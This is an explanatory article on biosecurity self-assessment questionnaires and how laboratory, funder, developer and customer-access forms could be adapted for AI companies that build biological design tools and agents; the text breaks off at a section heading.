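# Biosecurity self-assessment questionnaires for high-consequence AI systems

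## What a biosecurity self-assessment questionnaire is

A biosecurity self-assessment questionnaire is a fixed set of questions that an organisation answers about its own work with dangerous biology and the measures that keep this work from doing harm. Laboratories have used such questionnaires for more than a decade to find weak or missing measures before an accident, a theft or an outside inspection exposes them. Companies and research groups that build or use artificial intelligence for biology now have a similar task, because some AI systems can design biological molecules, advise on laboratory work or run parts of it. No standard questionnaire for AI exists, so an organisation that wants one has to adapt forms written for laboratories, grant applicants, AI developers or customers seeking access to a model.

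Some questions from laboratory assessments are easy to adapt for AI companies. In its risk assessment template, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) asks how laboratory staff account for dangerous material and how often they audit the inventory. An AI company can ask itself the same questions about copies of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. But a laboratory form doesn't cover whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, so somebody has to write that question from scratch.

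### Biosecurity and biosafety

Biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse and deliberate release of dangerous biological material. Biosafety means preventing accidents with it. Iris Vennis, of the Dutch public health institute RIVM, gave FHI, a Dutch federation of technology companies, a short version: biosafety protects people from pathogens, and biosecurity protects pathogens from people with bad intentions. (Farmers and conservationists also use "biosecurity" for keeping out invasive species, which is a separate subject.)

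The glossary in WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) includes accidental loss and accidental unauthorised access under biosecurity, so intent alone does not determine which word applies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, ties biosecurity more closely to intent and uses the word mainly for the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents.

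WHO's definition is probably the more useful one for an AI company. If an engineer accidentally exposes a restricted model to the internet, the company has a biosecurity incident even though the engineer meant no harm. WHO also counts software and data as material that can matter for biosecurity, so its definition could cover a model's files. It treats biosafety and biosecurity as a continuum because many measures, such as locked doors, inventories and training, protect against both carelessness and malice.

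### Which AI systems count as high-consequence

A high-consequence AI system is one whose misuse or failure could contribute to large-scale harm, here mainly through biology. The threshold for "large-scale" is a matter of choice. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with capabilities that could help someone cause a pandemic by creating an agent transmissible in humans, animals or plants. They give lower priority to toxins and non-transmissible pathogens because these can cause serious harm but do not spread by themselves. They also recommend assessing what a model enables its user to do rather than working from lists of named pathogens. WHO uses "high-consequence" more broadly for research, covering significant harm to people, animals, plants, the environment or the economy.

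An organisation has to choose one of these readings before it writes the questions, because a form that covers only pandemics will miss a model that could help with toxins. Much of the AI used in biology falls outside both readings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, sets aside most tools for benign classification, interpretation and quality control, and focuses on those that contribute to design, engineering and optimisation.

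General-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, raise concern because a person with little training can ask them to plan an experiment or explain why one failed. Whether this help carries over to laboratory work is still disputed. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 153 participants in which access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though it brought modest gains in intermediate steps. They also describe a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biosecurity tasks, in which novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The two studies measured different things, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. Still, models appear to help much more with digital work than with physical work. Some researchers think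 the difficulty of learning laboratory skills is overstated, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old.

Biological AI tools learn from biological data such as protein or gene sequences. They predict what a mutation does, or they propose new proteins and longer stretches of DNA. Their availability is as much a concern as their power. One survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 such tools across 76 countries. Its researchers examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They found no correlation between how easily a tool could be misused and how easy it was to obtain, so developers do not seem to be holding back the riskier ones. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, has pointed out that a developer that has published a model's weights can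 no longer enforce controls on how the weights are used. Questions about who may use the tool are therefore useful mainly before release.

Agents are AI systems that plan a series of steps and carry them out with other software, including biological tools and laboratory robots. The best evidence on their abilities comes from *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on biological tasks relevant to biosecurity. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on three kinds of task, including laboratory automation. In three follow-up laboratory experiments, a liquid-handling robot running scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high model assembled DNA with the expected sequence. This is far from making a weapon, but it shows that a robot can carry out an agent's instructions in a real laboratory.

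Agents also make it unreliable to assess each component alone and add up the results. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent combined with a biological tool may have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test either one alone. The combination can lower the expertise a beginner needs and extend what an expert can do.

None of this makes an AI system sufficient for an attack. Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long pathway, with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. A questionnaire for an AI company covers the part of that pathway the company controls.

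### The working vocabulary

Six terms come up whenever people write, answer or check these questionnaires. The examples in the table are about an imaginary company that offers researchers an AI agent with access to a protein-design tool.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm | Only researchers whose identity the company has checked can open an account |
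| Control boundary | The line between the components, people and data that a control covers and those it does not | The identity check covers customers on the website, but not contractors who reach the tool through an internal server |
| Auditability | Whether someone who was not involved can verify from records that a control existed and worked | A reviewer picks any account at random and finds the dated identity check behind it |
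| Gap | A difference between what a question requires and what the organisation can show | The question requires a yearly review of accounts, and the latest review on file is two years old |
| Evidence | A record, test result or configuration that supports an answer | An export of the current access list |
| Attestation | A signed statement that an answer is true, with or without evidence attached | The head of security signs a statement that every account holder passed the check |

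AI developers often use the word "safeguard" for controls that limit misuse of the model itself, such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access. But Chan and colleagues note that the training methods used to make chatbots behave safely transfer poorly to biological models, so a question about refusals may not make sense for a protein-design tool.

An organisation has a gap if it cannot show that a control was carried out, even if it was. Suppose the imaginary company reviewed its accounts last spring but nobody wrote it down. The control worked, but the company still has a gap because a newcomer would have to take someone's word for it. Staff tend to find this unfair at first, but the people who remember the review will eventually leave, and the company will then be unable to tell whether it happened.

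An honest answer can also give false assurance when a question leaves the boundaries of a control unclear. For example, the person who runs the website may answer yes to "Do you verify the identity of users?" without considering the contractors on the internal server, because she doesn't think of them as users.

### Self-assessment, capability evaluation, audit and certification

These four terms concern different questions, but people in the field use them loosely and sometimes substitute one for another in press releases.

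A self-assessment is what an organisation reports about itself. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard for this kind of work, defines a "first-party" assessment as one done by the person or organisation that provides, or is, the thing being assessed. An assessment is still first-party if the organisation pays a consultant to fill in the questionnaire, provided the consultant works on its behalf and under its control.

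A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Pannu and colleagues list the usual forms: automated tests, such as multiple-choice questions; red-teaming, in which people or other models try to draw out harmful capabilities; and uplift studies, in which some participants work with the model and others without it. The design principles in *ABC-Bench* add that evaluators should test models as agents with tools and specify precisely which humans they compare the models with. These evaluations don't show who can log in or whether anyone reads the logs, and controls can be strong or weak at any level of capability. A good questionnaire will include the evaluation score because it helps to decide how strict the controls should be, but a low score can't replace the other answers.

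An audit checks claims and practices against requirements. ISO/IEC specify that these requirements must be defined before the audit begins, which prevents the auditor from fitting them to whatever the company already does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor of the imaginary company would ask to see some of its identity checks rather than accept the answer "yes, we check identities". An audit is not necessarily independent, so it matters who carried it out. Under the ISO/IEC definitions a company can audit itself, whereas the "frontier AI audits" that Brundage and colleagues propose require an outside party with deep access to non-public information.

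Certification is narrower still. It is a third-party attestation about a product, process, system or person, according to *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which was a worldwide association of accreditation bodies. Standards bodies also use "attestation" more strictly than most compliance departments do. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines it as a statement, based on a decision after a review, that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. The statement is not a legal guarantee. A company that reviews and signs its own answers has made a declaration, the standards term for a first-party attestation, and should not call itself certified. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management, may be good evidence of how a company protects its model weights, but it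 does not cover whether the model helps people make pathogens.

### Who answers, and what follows from the answers

In laboratories, the people best placed to answer the questionnaire are biosafety officers, scientists and managers, often with an institutional biosafety committee to review the work. An AI company seldom has one person with a comparable overview. Security engineers know who can reach the weights, biologists on the evaluation team know what the model can do, and product managers know which customers have which features, so anyone who fills in the whole form alone will have to guess at some of the answers.

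Laboratories most often use the answers to fix their own weaknesses. The Netherlands Biosecurity Office (2015), which develops self-assessment tools for Dutch laboratories, listed several uses for them, including finding gaps, improving biosecurity and convincing management. Convincing management is an underrated use, because a biosafety officer who has repeatedly asked for money may do better with a completed form that shows the gap. WHO ties its risk ratings more firmly to action. A laboratory that rates the initial risk of an activity as high must put additional measures in place before starting it, and one that rates the risk as very high should consider alternatives to the activity.

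Questionnaires cover funding because grants can carry biosecurity conditions. In WHO's template, laboratories confirm that they have implemented their funder's rules and that the work has approval, for example from the biosafety committee.

In decisions about model access, unlike internal repair, the customer describes its own arrangements and the AI provider decides. Guerra argues against blanket prohibitions and for managed access, which means defining precisely who is a legitimate user and then giving those people the most powerful tools they need. The Frontier Model Forum likewise suggests that developers consider trusted access for safe and defensive uses before they open biological tools more widely. A provider that follows this advice needs to learn about its applicants, and a questionnaire takes relatively little effort.

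Release is the hardest decision to undo. Pannu and colleagues want models evaluated before deployment, so that a developer can still modify a worrying model or limit access to it. A questionnaire completed at that stage records whether the safeguards in the release plan exist yet.

The consequences of a questionnaire's result will affect how people answer it. A team that fills in a form for its own use loses little by admitting a gap, but once a grant, an account or a launch date depends on the result, the same team has a reason to interpret each question in its own favor. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest inside AI companies, where safety teams are under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead.

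There is no standard questionnaire, for reasons that a better form would not fix. Pannu and colleagues found no common industry approach to evaluating biological AI models, and Chan and colleagues (2026) found that developers and policymakers still had not clearly and consistently defined which capabilities create the greatest risk. Without that agreement, two careful organisations can reasonably write quite different questions. The Frontier Model Forum also says that its members, governments and researchers have yet to establish standards for agents and biological tools. For now, a completed questionnaire is hard to interpret without seeing the questions and knowing who wrote them and for what kind of organisation.

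## The questionnaires in use and how each one works

The forms for laboratories, funders, developers and customers differ a good deal in who answers them and what happens afterwards. A laboratory can complete the oldest form in private and throw the result away, but a customer who gives a false answer on one of the newest can lose its contract.

### Three Dutch tools for laboratories

The Netherlands Biosecurity Office has built three free web tools for people who work with dangerous biology. RIVM, which houses the office, still lists all three. The Self-scan Toolkit gives a quick indication of an organisation's strong and weak points, and the Vulnerability Scan covers the same subjects in more depth. The Dual-Use Quickscan assesses a research project and helps a researcher judge whether somebody could misuse the results.

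The office developed the Self-scan Toolkit in 2012 and 2013 with the Dutch Platform of Biosafety Professionals and other experts. *Novel Dutch Self-Assessment Biosecurity Toolkit to Identify Biorisk Gaps* (Sijnesael, van den Berg and colleagues, 2014) describes how representatives of laboratories and government met several times to write the questions and check that the intended users could apply them. The group sorted the questions into eight areas, called pillars. The experts added management as the eighth because they thought a biosecurity programme could not succeed without senior managers' commitment.

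Other organisations have borrowed the pillars. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), a Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) guide for research funders, contains a slightly longer version of the list. The middle column below paraphrases NTI's questions. The right-hand column adapts them to the imaginary company from the previous section, which offers researchers an AI agent with a protein-design tool. These adaptations are illustrations and come from neither organisation.

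| Pillar | Question for a laboratory | Possible question for the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Do employees know the hazards of the pathogens they work with? | Do engineers know which of the system's capabilities could help someone cause harm? |
| Personnel reliability | Has the laboratory screened its staff? | Has the company screened everyone who can copy the weights, including contractors? |
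| Information security | Does the laboratory protect sensitive data and research? | Who can read the test results that describe dangerous capabilities? |
| Accountability for materials | Does the laboratory track high-risk materials and control access to them? | Can the company account for every copy of the weights? |
| Physical security | Does the building have several layers of security? | Who can enter the rooms that hold the servers? |
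| Transport security | Do shipments and exports comply with the rules? | How does the company protect the weights when it sends them to a partner? |
| Emergency response | Do protocols exist for emergencies inside and outside the building? | Who can cut off access at night, and when did they last practise it? |
| Management | Has the laboratory documented roles, rules and procedures? | Which executive is responsible for these controls? |

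Personnel reliability probably needs the least adaptation for AI. To show why it matters, Sijnesael and colleagues cite the 2001 anthrax letters, which infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The spores came from a government laboratory in the national biodefence programme, so keeping outsiders out would not have been enough. An AI company faces the same risk from an employee who is authorised to use the model weights and decides to copy them.

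#### How the Self-scan Toolkit works

Anyone from laboratory employees to managers can fill in the toolkit. For each pillar, the user answers up to ten yes-or-no questions, each with an explanation beside it. The developers advise users who are unsure to answer "no", because the tool then suggests an improvement. The toolkit shows a percentage for each pillar and takes the lowest as the overall score, which directs attention to the weakest area. Users also get a list of relevant laws and good practices. The tool is anonymous and the office stores no results, so it is up to the laboratory whether to act on a bad score.

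Sijnesael and colleagues illustrate the toolkit with two invented organisations. One is a university hospital with a high-containment diagnostic laboratory. It keeps good track of its materials and has procedures for emergencies, but outsiders can easily walk into the hospital, and the staff understand accidents better than misuse. It has gaps in awareness, personnel reliability, physical security and management. The other is a company that develops influenza vaccines. Because it has patents to protect, it checks its employees' backgrounds, controls its entrance strictly and documents its research well. But it has no procedure for what to do if its own research turns out to be open to misuse.

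The vaccine company example is a useful warning for AI developers, who can also have excellent security for commercial reasons and still not know what to do when a test reveals that their model has a dangerous capability. But both examples are fictional, so they illustrate possible results but don't show whether the toolkit finds gaps that real laboratories would otherwise miss.

*Biosecurity self-assessment toolkit and vulnerability assay* (van den Berg, 2015) reported that professionals soon asked for a less abstract tool, with more answer options than yes and no and more practical examples, but didn't want it to be too detailed, too time-consuming or obligatory. The office responded with a tool meant to sit between the quick self-scan and a full risk analysis. These requests are hard to satisfy together, and anyone who designs a questionnaire for an AI company should expect to hear the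 same ones.

#### What the Vulnerability Scan added

The Vulnerability Scan went online in November 2017. *The Vulnerability Scan, a Web Tool to Increase Institutional Biosecurity Resilience* (Meulenbelt, van Passel and colleagues, 2019) describes its design. The scan keeps the older toolkit's eight pillars but replaces the yes/no questions with at least three multiple-choice questions per pillar. Under management, for example, it asks "How is management involved in biosecurity?", with answers ranging from "highly engaged" to "unaware of biosecurity aspects". For each answer, it lists the associated risks and measures to reduce them. A laboratory whose managers show little interest in biosecurity therefore gets different advice from one whose managers are unaware of it, whereas the older toolkit would record both as "no".

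Users can also work through short, realistic scenarios. For each one, they consider whether it could happen in their own organisation, what would follow and what would prevent it. In one scenario, an experiment makes a harmless strain much more dangerous. Laboratories can also use the scenarios for table-top exercises, in which staff talk through their response to an imagined incident.

Real incidents are a good source of scenarios. Meulenbelt and colleagues recall that in 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration found vials labelled as smallpox while taking inventory before a laboratory move, although only two institutes in the world are supposed to hold that virus. The equivalent at an AI company might be finding a forgotten copy of a restricted model while clearing out an old server. Engineers who would tick "yes, we track all copies" may be less sure after discussing that story.

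The office consulted specialists on individual pillars. Information security managers suggested dividing their subject into availability (whether systems keep working), integrity (whether the data are correct) and confidentiality (whether only authorised people can see the data). Physical security experts suggested defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that one failure does not expose everything. The office recommends that several people from an organisation answer together, since the questions cover many areas. They can choose to complete only some of the pillars. They then receive a report on their vulnerabilities, the associated risks and possible measures, and they can repeat the scan later to check whether they have fixed any of the vulnerabilities.

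Before the launch, 40 experts tried out the tool, including biosafety officers, occupational health professionals and specialists in human, animal and plant pathogens. Each filled in a standard questionnaire about the tool's content, language and ease of use, and examined two pillars closely, one within their expertise and one that interested them. The developers then revised the content. This was a sensible usability test, but Meulenbelt and colleagues give no figures from it. They also did not test whether two people at the same laboratory would choose the same answers, or whether laboratories became more secure after using the scan.

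They also warn that the scan does not replace a risk assessment. It identifies vulnerabilities, but the risk also depends on what an organisation holds and who might want it. An unlocked freezer matters much more if it contains a dangerous pathogen than if its contents are harmless.

#### The Dual-Use Quickscan

Dual-use research is well-intended research that someone could misuse. Vennis, Schaap and colleagues (2021) observe in *Dual-Use Quickscan* that authorities often assess dual-use concerns only when a paper is about to be published, after the work is finished. The Quickscan is meant to prompt discussion earlier. A researcher answers 15 questions before starting a project and repeats them periodically, particularly after an important change or an unexpected result, when applying for a grant, and before publication.

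The questions fall into three themes:

- the characteristics of the biological agent, such as how it spreads and whether medical countermeasures exist
- the knowledge and technology that the research produces
- the possible consequences of misuse for ecology, the economy and society

The developers drew the questions from existing assessment frameworks, including those of the US National Research Council and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, and kept only the most important aspects so that the tool would stay short. A committee of researchers and safety experts from universities, industry and government then checked the wording and looked for missing themes. Each question comes with examples from published research. One example, yeast that turns sugar into opiates, shows that work can be open to misuse without involving a dangerous pathogen.

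The researcher can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". The more "yes" answers there are, the more likely the work is to have dual-use potential. If every answer is "no", such potential is unlikely, but Vennis and colleagues do not rule it out. They recommend that a researcher with even one "yes" or "unknown" talk to a biorisk management adviser, who is often a biosafety officer. The adviser and the researcher may then carry out a risk assessment and write a plan to reduce the risks. If they still have doubts, they can take the project to a committee that may include senior managers, virologists or ethicists.

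The answer "unknown" is probably the most useful idea for an AI company to borrow. Answering "no" when in doubt makes sense in the Self-scan Toolkit, because a manager who doesn't know whether a control exists can't rely on it. The same rule would work badly for questions about capabilities, because a developer often cannot know before training whether a model will be able to do something dangerous. Answering "no" would hide the uncertainty that calls for a test.

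The Quickscan's intended users include people in bioinformatics and people who work only with knowledge about microorganisms, so a group that trains a model on viral sequences could use it unchanged. It would help them decide whether the research needs a closer look, but it doesn't cover who can download the finished model.

### What research funders ask before they pay

Funders can insist on changes before a project starts, when changes are still easy to make. NTI wrote its guidance for the funder's own reviewers, who assess what the applicant has written and ask for any missing information. The guidance becomes part of a self-assessment only when a funder puts the questions into its application form, which NTI suggests as an option. The review follows the judgement of scientific merit and covers only shortlisted proposals, so funders do not spend time assessing the risks of projects they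 would reject anyway.

Reviewers begin with a rapid screen:

1. They ask whether the research is entirely *in silico*, meaning that it takes place on computers with no laboratory work. If so, they leave the screen and use whatever other guidelines they have.
2. For all other proposals, they ask whether the work involves pathogens with known epidemic or pandemic risk, changes that could give a biological agent greater capacity for large-scale harm, or agents whose capacity for such harm is unknown.
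3. If none of these applies, the proposal goes through the funder's ordinary safety and ethics checks. If any of them does, the reviewers carry out a detailed assessment.

In the detailed assessment, reviewers consider how much harm the research could do and how likely that harm is. Some questions about likelihood cover the safety staff's experience and the institution's track record. Reviewers also ask whether a safer approach could produce the same knowledge or a comparable benefit to public health. For research that could cause widespread harm to people, NTI requires applicants to show that the work would be safe, secure and responsible, that measures have reduced the remaining risk as far as possible, that substantial public health benefits are likely soon, and that no safer research could achieve the same ends.

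The last part of the guidance covers the measures the applicant has in place. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether a biosecurity plan exists and whether the researchers will check for sensitive information before publishing. Each answer leads to a next step. For example, if the applicant has no plan to pause work and notify the funder after an unexpected and serious finding, the funder should require one before the project proceeds. An AI company could adopt the question about this plan almost word for word, replacing "finding" with "capability".

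The first step of the screen excludes much of the work that a developer of biological AI tools would propose. NTI says there that its guidance for entirely computational work is "still under development". It also excludes proposals that use AI to design, synthesise or optimise biology in ways that could lead to physical products, and promises a separate framework for them. Neither document seems to have appeared. As of August, the activity listed for 2026 on NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* page included an essay about the existing guidance, but no guidance for computational work.

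The delay is awkward because funders have recognised the problem for some time. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) is a set of voluntary commitments for organisations that fund life science research. It gives computational research with potentially harmful applications as an example of what funders might review before awarding money, but a funder that follows this suggestion has to find its own questions.

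#### CEPI's form for AI tools

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, issued a questionnaire template in February 2026 for projects that develop AI tools (CEPI, 2026). The template covers large language models, biological AI tools, systems that connect the two, and agents. It is probably the closest available equivalent to a biosecurity self-assessment for AI, although CEPI designed it for its own grants.

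Applicants describe the tool, its intended use and any laboratory work that will follow from it. They then rate four matters and justify each rating:

- whether an expert could use the tool to cause harm more easily than with existing methods
- whether it could enable a non-expert to cause harm, deliberately or by accident
- how far it operates without human guidance
- how its benefits compare with its risks

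Separating experts from non-experts is a good decision, because a tool can help one group without helping the other. A specialised protein-design model might save an expert weeks and be useless to a beginner, while a chatbot that explains basic techniques might help only the beginner. A single question about "misuse potential" would hide this difference, which matters because the two tools need different controls.

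CEPI also asks about existing or planned safeguards. Applicants say who will have access, whether they excluded harmful data from training, what restrictions the interface has, and who will test the tool inside and outside the organisation. Applicants who intend to make the tool fully open-source have to justify it. They must also say whether the proposal includes safety testing and a budget for it.

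At the end, applicants rate the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. They fill in a row for each of several risk areas and then give an overall rating. The template has no formula for the overall rating. The principal investigator signs a statement that the information is accurate and promises to report changes in the assessed risk as soon as reasonably possible.

CEPI's biosecurity and scientific teams review the form. They can request more information, reject the proposal, send it for further review within CEPI, agree in principle with extra oversight before funding, or accept it. CEPI may also require outside experts to evaluate a tool whose risk is high or uncertain, or require the awardee to limit who can use it. It will sometimes pay for work to reduce the risks, which gives applicants a reason to disclose them.

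The questions about harm are the hardest on the form. An applicant may have no model to test yet, and a vaccine researcher may know little about how people misuse AI. CEPI points applicants to examples of misuse from RAND and the US standards institute NIST, but the rating remains an educated guess until somebody tests the tool.

### Ratings for developers of biological AI tools

Developers can compare their tool with others using the Global Risk Index, which RAND compiled with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Its assessors examined 57 state-of-the-art biological AI tools for capabilities open to misuse. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they should be followed up case by case, leaving 29 with neither rating. The open-source figures that Chan and colleagues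 cite appear to come from this survey, since the number of tools matches.

Outside researchers produced the index's ratings, so it is not a self-assessment. But developers can apply its criteria to their own work, and CEPI refers applicants to the index's risk-level rubric for this purpose. A rating has no automatic consequence, and RAND cannot make a developer withdraw a tool rated red.

RAND acknowledges that existing assessments of this kind are mostly static, so they can miss tools released or updated soon after the assessors finish. It is therefore building an online observatory that will search for new tools, sort them with the help of a language model and pass the important ones to experts. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will get the detailed assessments.

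The observatory is also supposed to include a self-assessment, the RIO calculator. Developers will enter a model's characteristics and their deployment choices, and receive a risk rating and suggested voluntary safeguards. As of late August 2026, RAND still said it "will develop" the calculator, and there was no sign of a release.

Including deployment choices is promising because a developer could enter the same model twice, once as a free download and once as a service for approved researchers, and compare the results before choosing how to release it.

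RAND calls its planned self-assessment "calibrated" but does not explain what it will calibrate the ratings against. The 57 expert assessments are the obvious candidate, and it would be useful to check how often developers rating their own tools choose the same colour as the experts. RAND says the calculator will not function as a safety certificate. Nobody will verify what developers enter, so a developer who understates a model's abilities will presumably receive a reassuring answer.

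### What customers must promise to get access

OpenAI has two application routes with published terms or criteria. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organisations that want to use the company's mainline models for legitimate biological work. The *Request access* form is for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life science research.

Applicants for access to the mainline models must show who they are, which organisation they belong to and that they have authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI can ask for further documents before approval and at any time while access lasts.

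#### Misconduct, insiders and a named lead

The terms for biology research include statements about three arrangements inside the customer's organisation. The first is a policy on misconduct with channels for reporting it, such as anonymous reporting or protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI does not give its reasons, but such channels are useful because a user's colleagues are far more likely to notice what the user does with the model's answers than OpenAI, which can see what the user types.

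Applicants also confirm that they have basic controls on insider risk, the danger that a person with legitimate access misuses it. OpenAI's examples are periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and separation of duties for privileged roles. Separation of duties means that no one can carry out a sensitive task alone. At a biotechnology firm, for instance, the scientist who requests an account should not also approve it.

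Finally, the organisation must name a lead responsible for monitoring insider threats and overseeing access to the programme. This requirement is easy to satisfy on paper. A small laboratory will probably name the head of the group, who may also be its heaviest user of the model. A stricter questionnaire would include a follow-up question about whether the lead can see the access records and has time to read them.

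The GPT-Rosalind form covers similar topics under the heading of governance and safety oversight, and covers security more extensively. OpenAI expects organisations to give access only to people with a defined and approved need, limit each person to the permissions they require, and withdraw access promptly when it is no longer needed. The person who submits the form certifies the answers and then verifies their identity with a government document.

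#### How an answer becomes a warranty

Under OpenAI's terms for biology research, the customer "represents and warrants" that its answers are true and correct in all respects, which makes their accuracy a contractual promise. The application is part of the customer's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI treats false or misleading information, or a failure to report that an answer has become outdated, as a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify strong remedies.

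OpenAI can respond by suspending or ending access without a refund, demanding more assurances, or pursuing legal remedies. The customer also agrees to cover certain costs if a third party brings a claim because someone used the access in violation of the terms. Government bodies that cannot lawfully make this promise are exempt.

The signatory confirms that the information is accurate to the best of her knowledge after a proper inquiry, but the organisation warrants its accuracy without that qualification. An honest mistake could therefore put the organisation in breach even though the signatory did nothing wrong. Before signing, she would be wise to collect the latest access review and the name of the person who carried it out.

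The organisation must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, any misuse or compromise of its access, and any violation of the terms. A suspicion is enough, so the organisation can't wait for an internal investigation to finish. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the 24 hours start when the event happens or when somebody notices it. In either case the duty is hard to meet without someone who watches the accounts at weekends, and applicants should consider whether they have such a person before they agree.

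#### After approval

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, after an institution is approved, a verified owner or administrator, who may be someone other than the applicant, must accept the terms and authorise activation before anyone gets access. The organisation then has to decide which of its members can use the model, since belonging to an approved workspace is not enough.

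The two tiers are Rosalind Discovery, for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Rosalind Research, for frontier biology. An organisation with Discovery access needs another review to move up to Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, perhaps because Research customers have already passed a more demanding review, though OpenAI does not give this reason. Use through the programming interface needs separate approval, and customers in either tier may not give outsiders access to the model through their own products.

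An administrator can give an honest answer that is wrong. In workspaces with custom roles, she can switch the model off in one role while a second role still grants the same person access. If she has checked only the first role, her statement that "only approved users have access" may be false. OpenAI therefore instructs administrators to review all of a user's roles.

#### Comparable forms elsewhere

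OpenAI's present forms follow an earlier arrangement. Its *Life science research special access program* is for selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved institutions receive more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block help with weapons. Institutions request the application from their account representative.

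Anthropic, which develops Claude, uses similar criteria. In 2025 it reported that it let some users work without its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous output, after staff manually checked the legitimacy of their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1 only through trusted access programmes, with safeguards designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. These sources describe what Anthropic looks at but don't provide a set of questions that another company could copy. For developers that want to build such a scheme for biological AI tools, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes access tiers and criteria for legitimate users.

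### Choosing between them

The table compares the current versions of the forms. Only the Dutch tools and the two applicant forms, from CEPI and OpenAI, are self-assessments that an organisation can complete today.

| | Who answers | What the questions cover | How the result comes about | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laboratories:** Dutch tools | Safety officers, managers and researchers | Eight pillars of security, or the misuse potential of a project | The tool shows scores, a report of weaknesses, or an indication of dual-use potential | Voluntary repairs, or a talk with an adviser |
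| **Funders:** NTI and CEPI | Funder's reviewers (NTI) or applicants (CEPI) | Potential harm, benefits, alternatives and planned safeguards | Reviewers follow a sequence of questions, or check the applicant's own ratings | Funding, conditions, further review or rejection |
| **Developers:** RAND | Outside assessors now, developers once the calculator exists | Dangerous capabilities and, in the calculator, deployment choices | Experts assign a colour, and the calculator will generate a rating | Follow-up or voluntary safeguards |
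| **Customers:** OpenAI | An authorised person at the customer | Identity, purpose, misconduct channels, insider risk and oversight | OpenAI reviews the application and verifies identity | Access or refusal, then contractual duties |

A reasonable rule is to start with the form written for the decision at hand. An organisation that wants to repair its own controls should begin with the Vulnerability Scan, and one deciding whether to start or fund an AI project should begin with CEPI's template. A developer about to release a biological tool can use the Global Risk Index's rubric until the calculator exists. A company that needs to screen customers can adapt OpenAI's questions, preferably with a lawyer's help on the warranties.

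Most AI companies will face more than one of these decisions. The imaginary company would need the eight pillars for its own staff and servers, CEPI's questions for the agent and the protein-design tool together, and something like OpenAI's form for researchers who apply for accounts. It should not merge them into one document. The Dutch Vulnerability Scan is anonymous so that people feel comfortable answering honestly, and they would lose that comfort if their answers were part of a contract.

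## Writing the questions and scoring the answers

Writing or adapting questions for an AI company has a natural order. The writer first settles which system the form covers and which decision it will inform, then how deep to go and which topics to include. Managers will want to see the scoring first, but it comes last, after the writer has worded the questions, decided what evidence each answer needs and chosen who will answer.

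*Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk, collected in November 2022. The 13 frameworks that laid out a procedure all relied on a questionnaire or checklist. The results depended mainly on the assessors' subjective judgement, and many frameworks listed questions without considering how the answer to one might affect another. These frameworks concern AI ethics in general rather than biology, and Xia and colleagues read them but did not observe anyone using them. The study is therefore a good guide to where problems are likely, but it doesn't show how often a weak question has led to a bad decision.

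### Fix the system and the decision

Tarnside Proteins is a more detailed version of the imaginary company in the earlier sections. It has a protein-design model, and customers' software sends requests to the model and receives results through an API. Tarnside also runs a language-model agent that takes customers' requests in ordinary English and calls the protein model for them. When a customer wants the physical protein, Tarnside sends the design to another firm's contract laboratory, where robots make and test the protein.

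If Tarnside's form refers only to "the system", the protein modellers will answer for their model, the agent team for the agent, and perhaps nobody for the laboratory. The first page should therefore name all three, with version numbers and a date.

The questionnaire should also name the decision it will inform. A Tarnside scientist now approves each order before it goes to the laboratory, and the company wants to know whether the agent could safely send orders by itself. Naming that decision makes the questions much easier to choose. Whether the laboratory screens incoming orders matters a great deal here, but questions about the locks on Tarnside's office can go on another form.

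*Biosecurity Risk Assessment in the Life Sciences* (Himmel, 2023), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute proposal for a scientists' toolkit, likewise begins with the reason for the assessment, because it helps determine who should take part. Himmel proposes that scientists do the first assessment while planning a project and review it periodically.

### Set the depth before anyone answers

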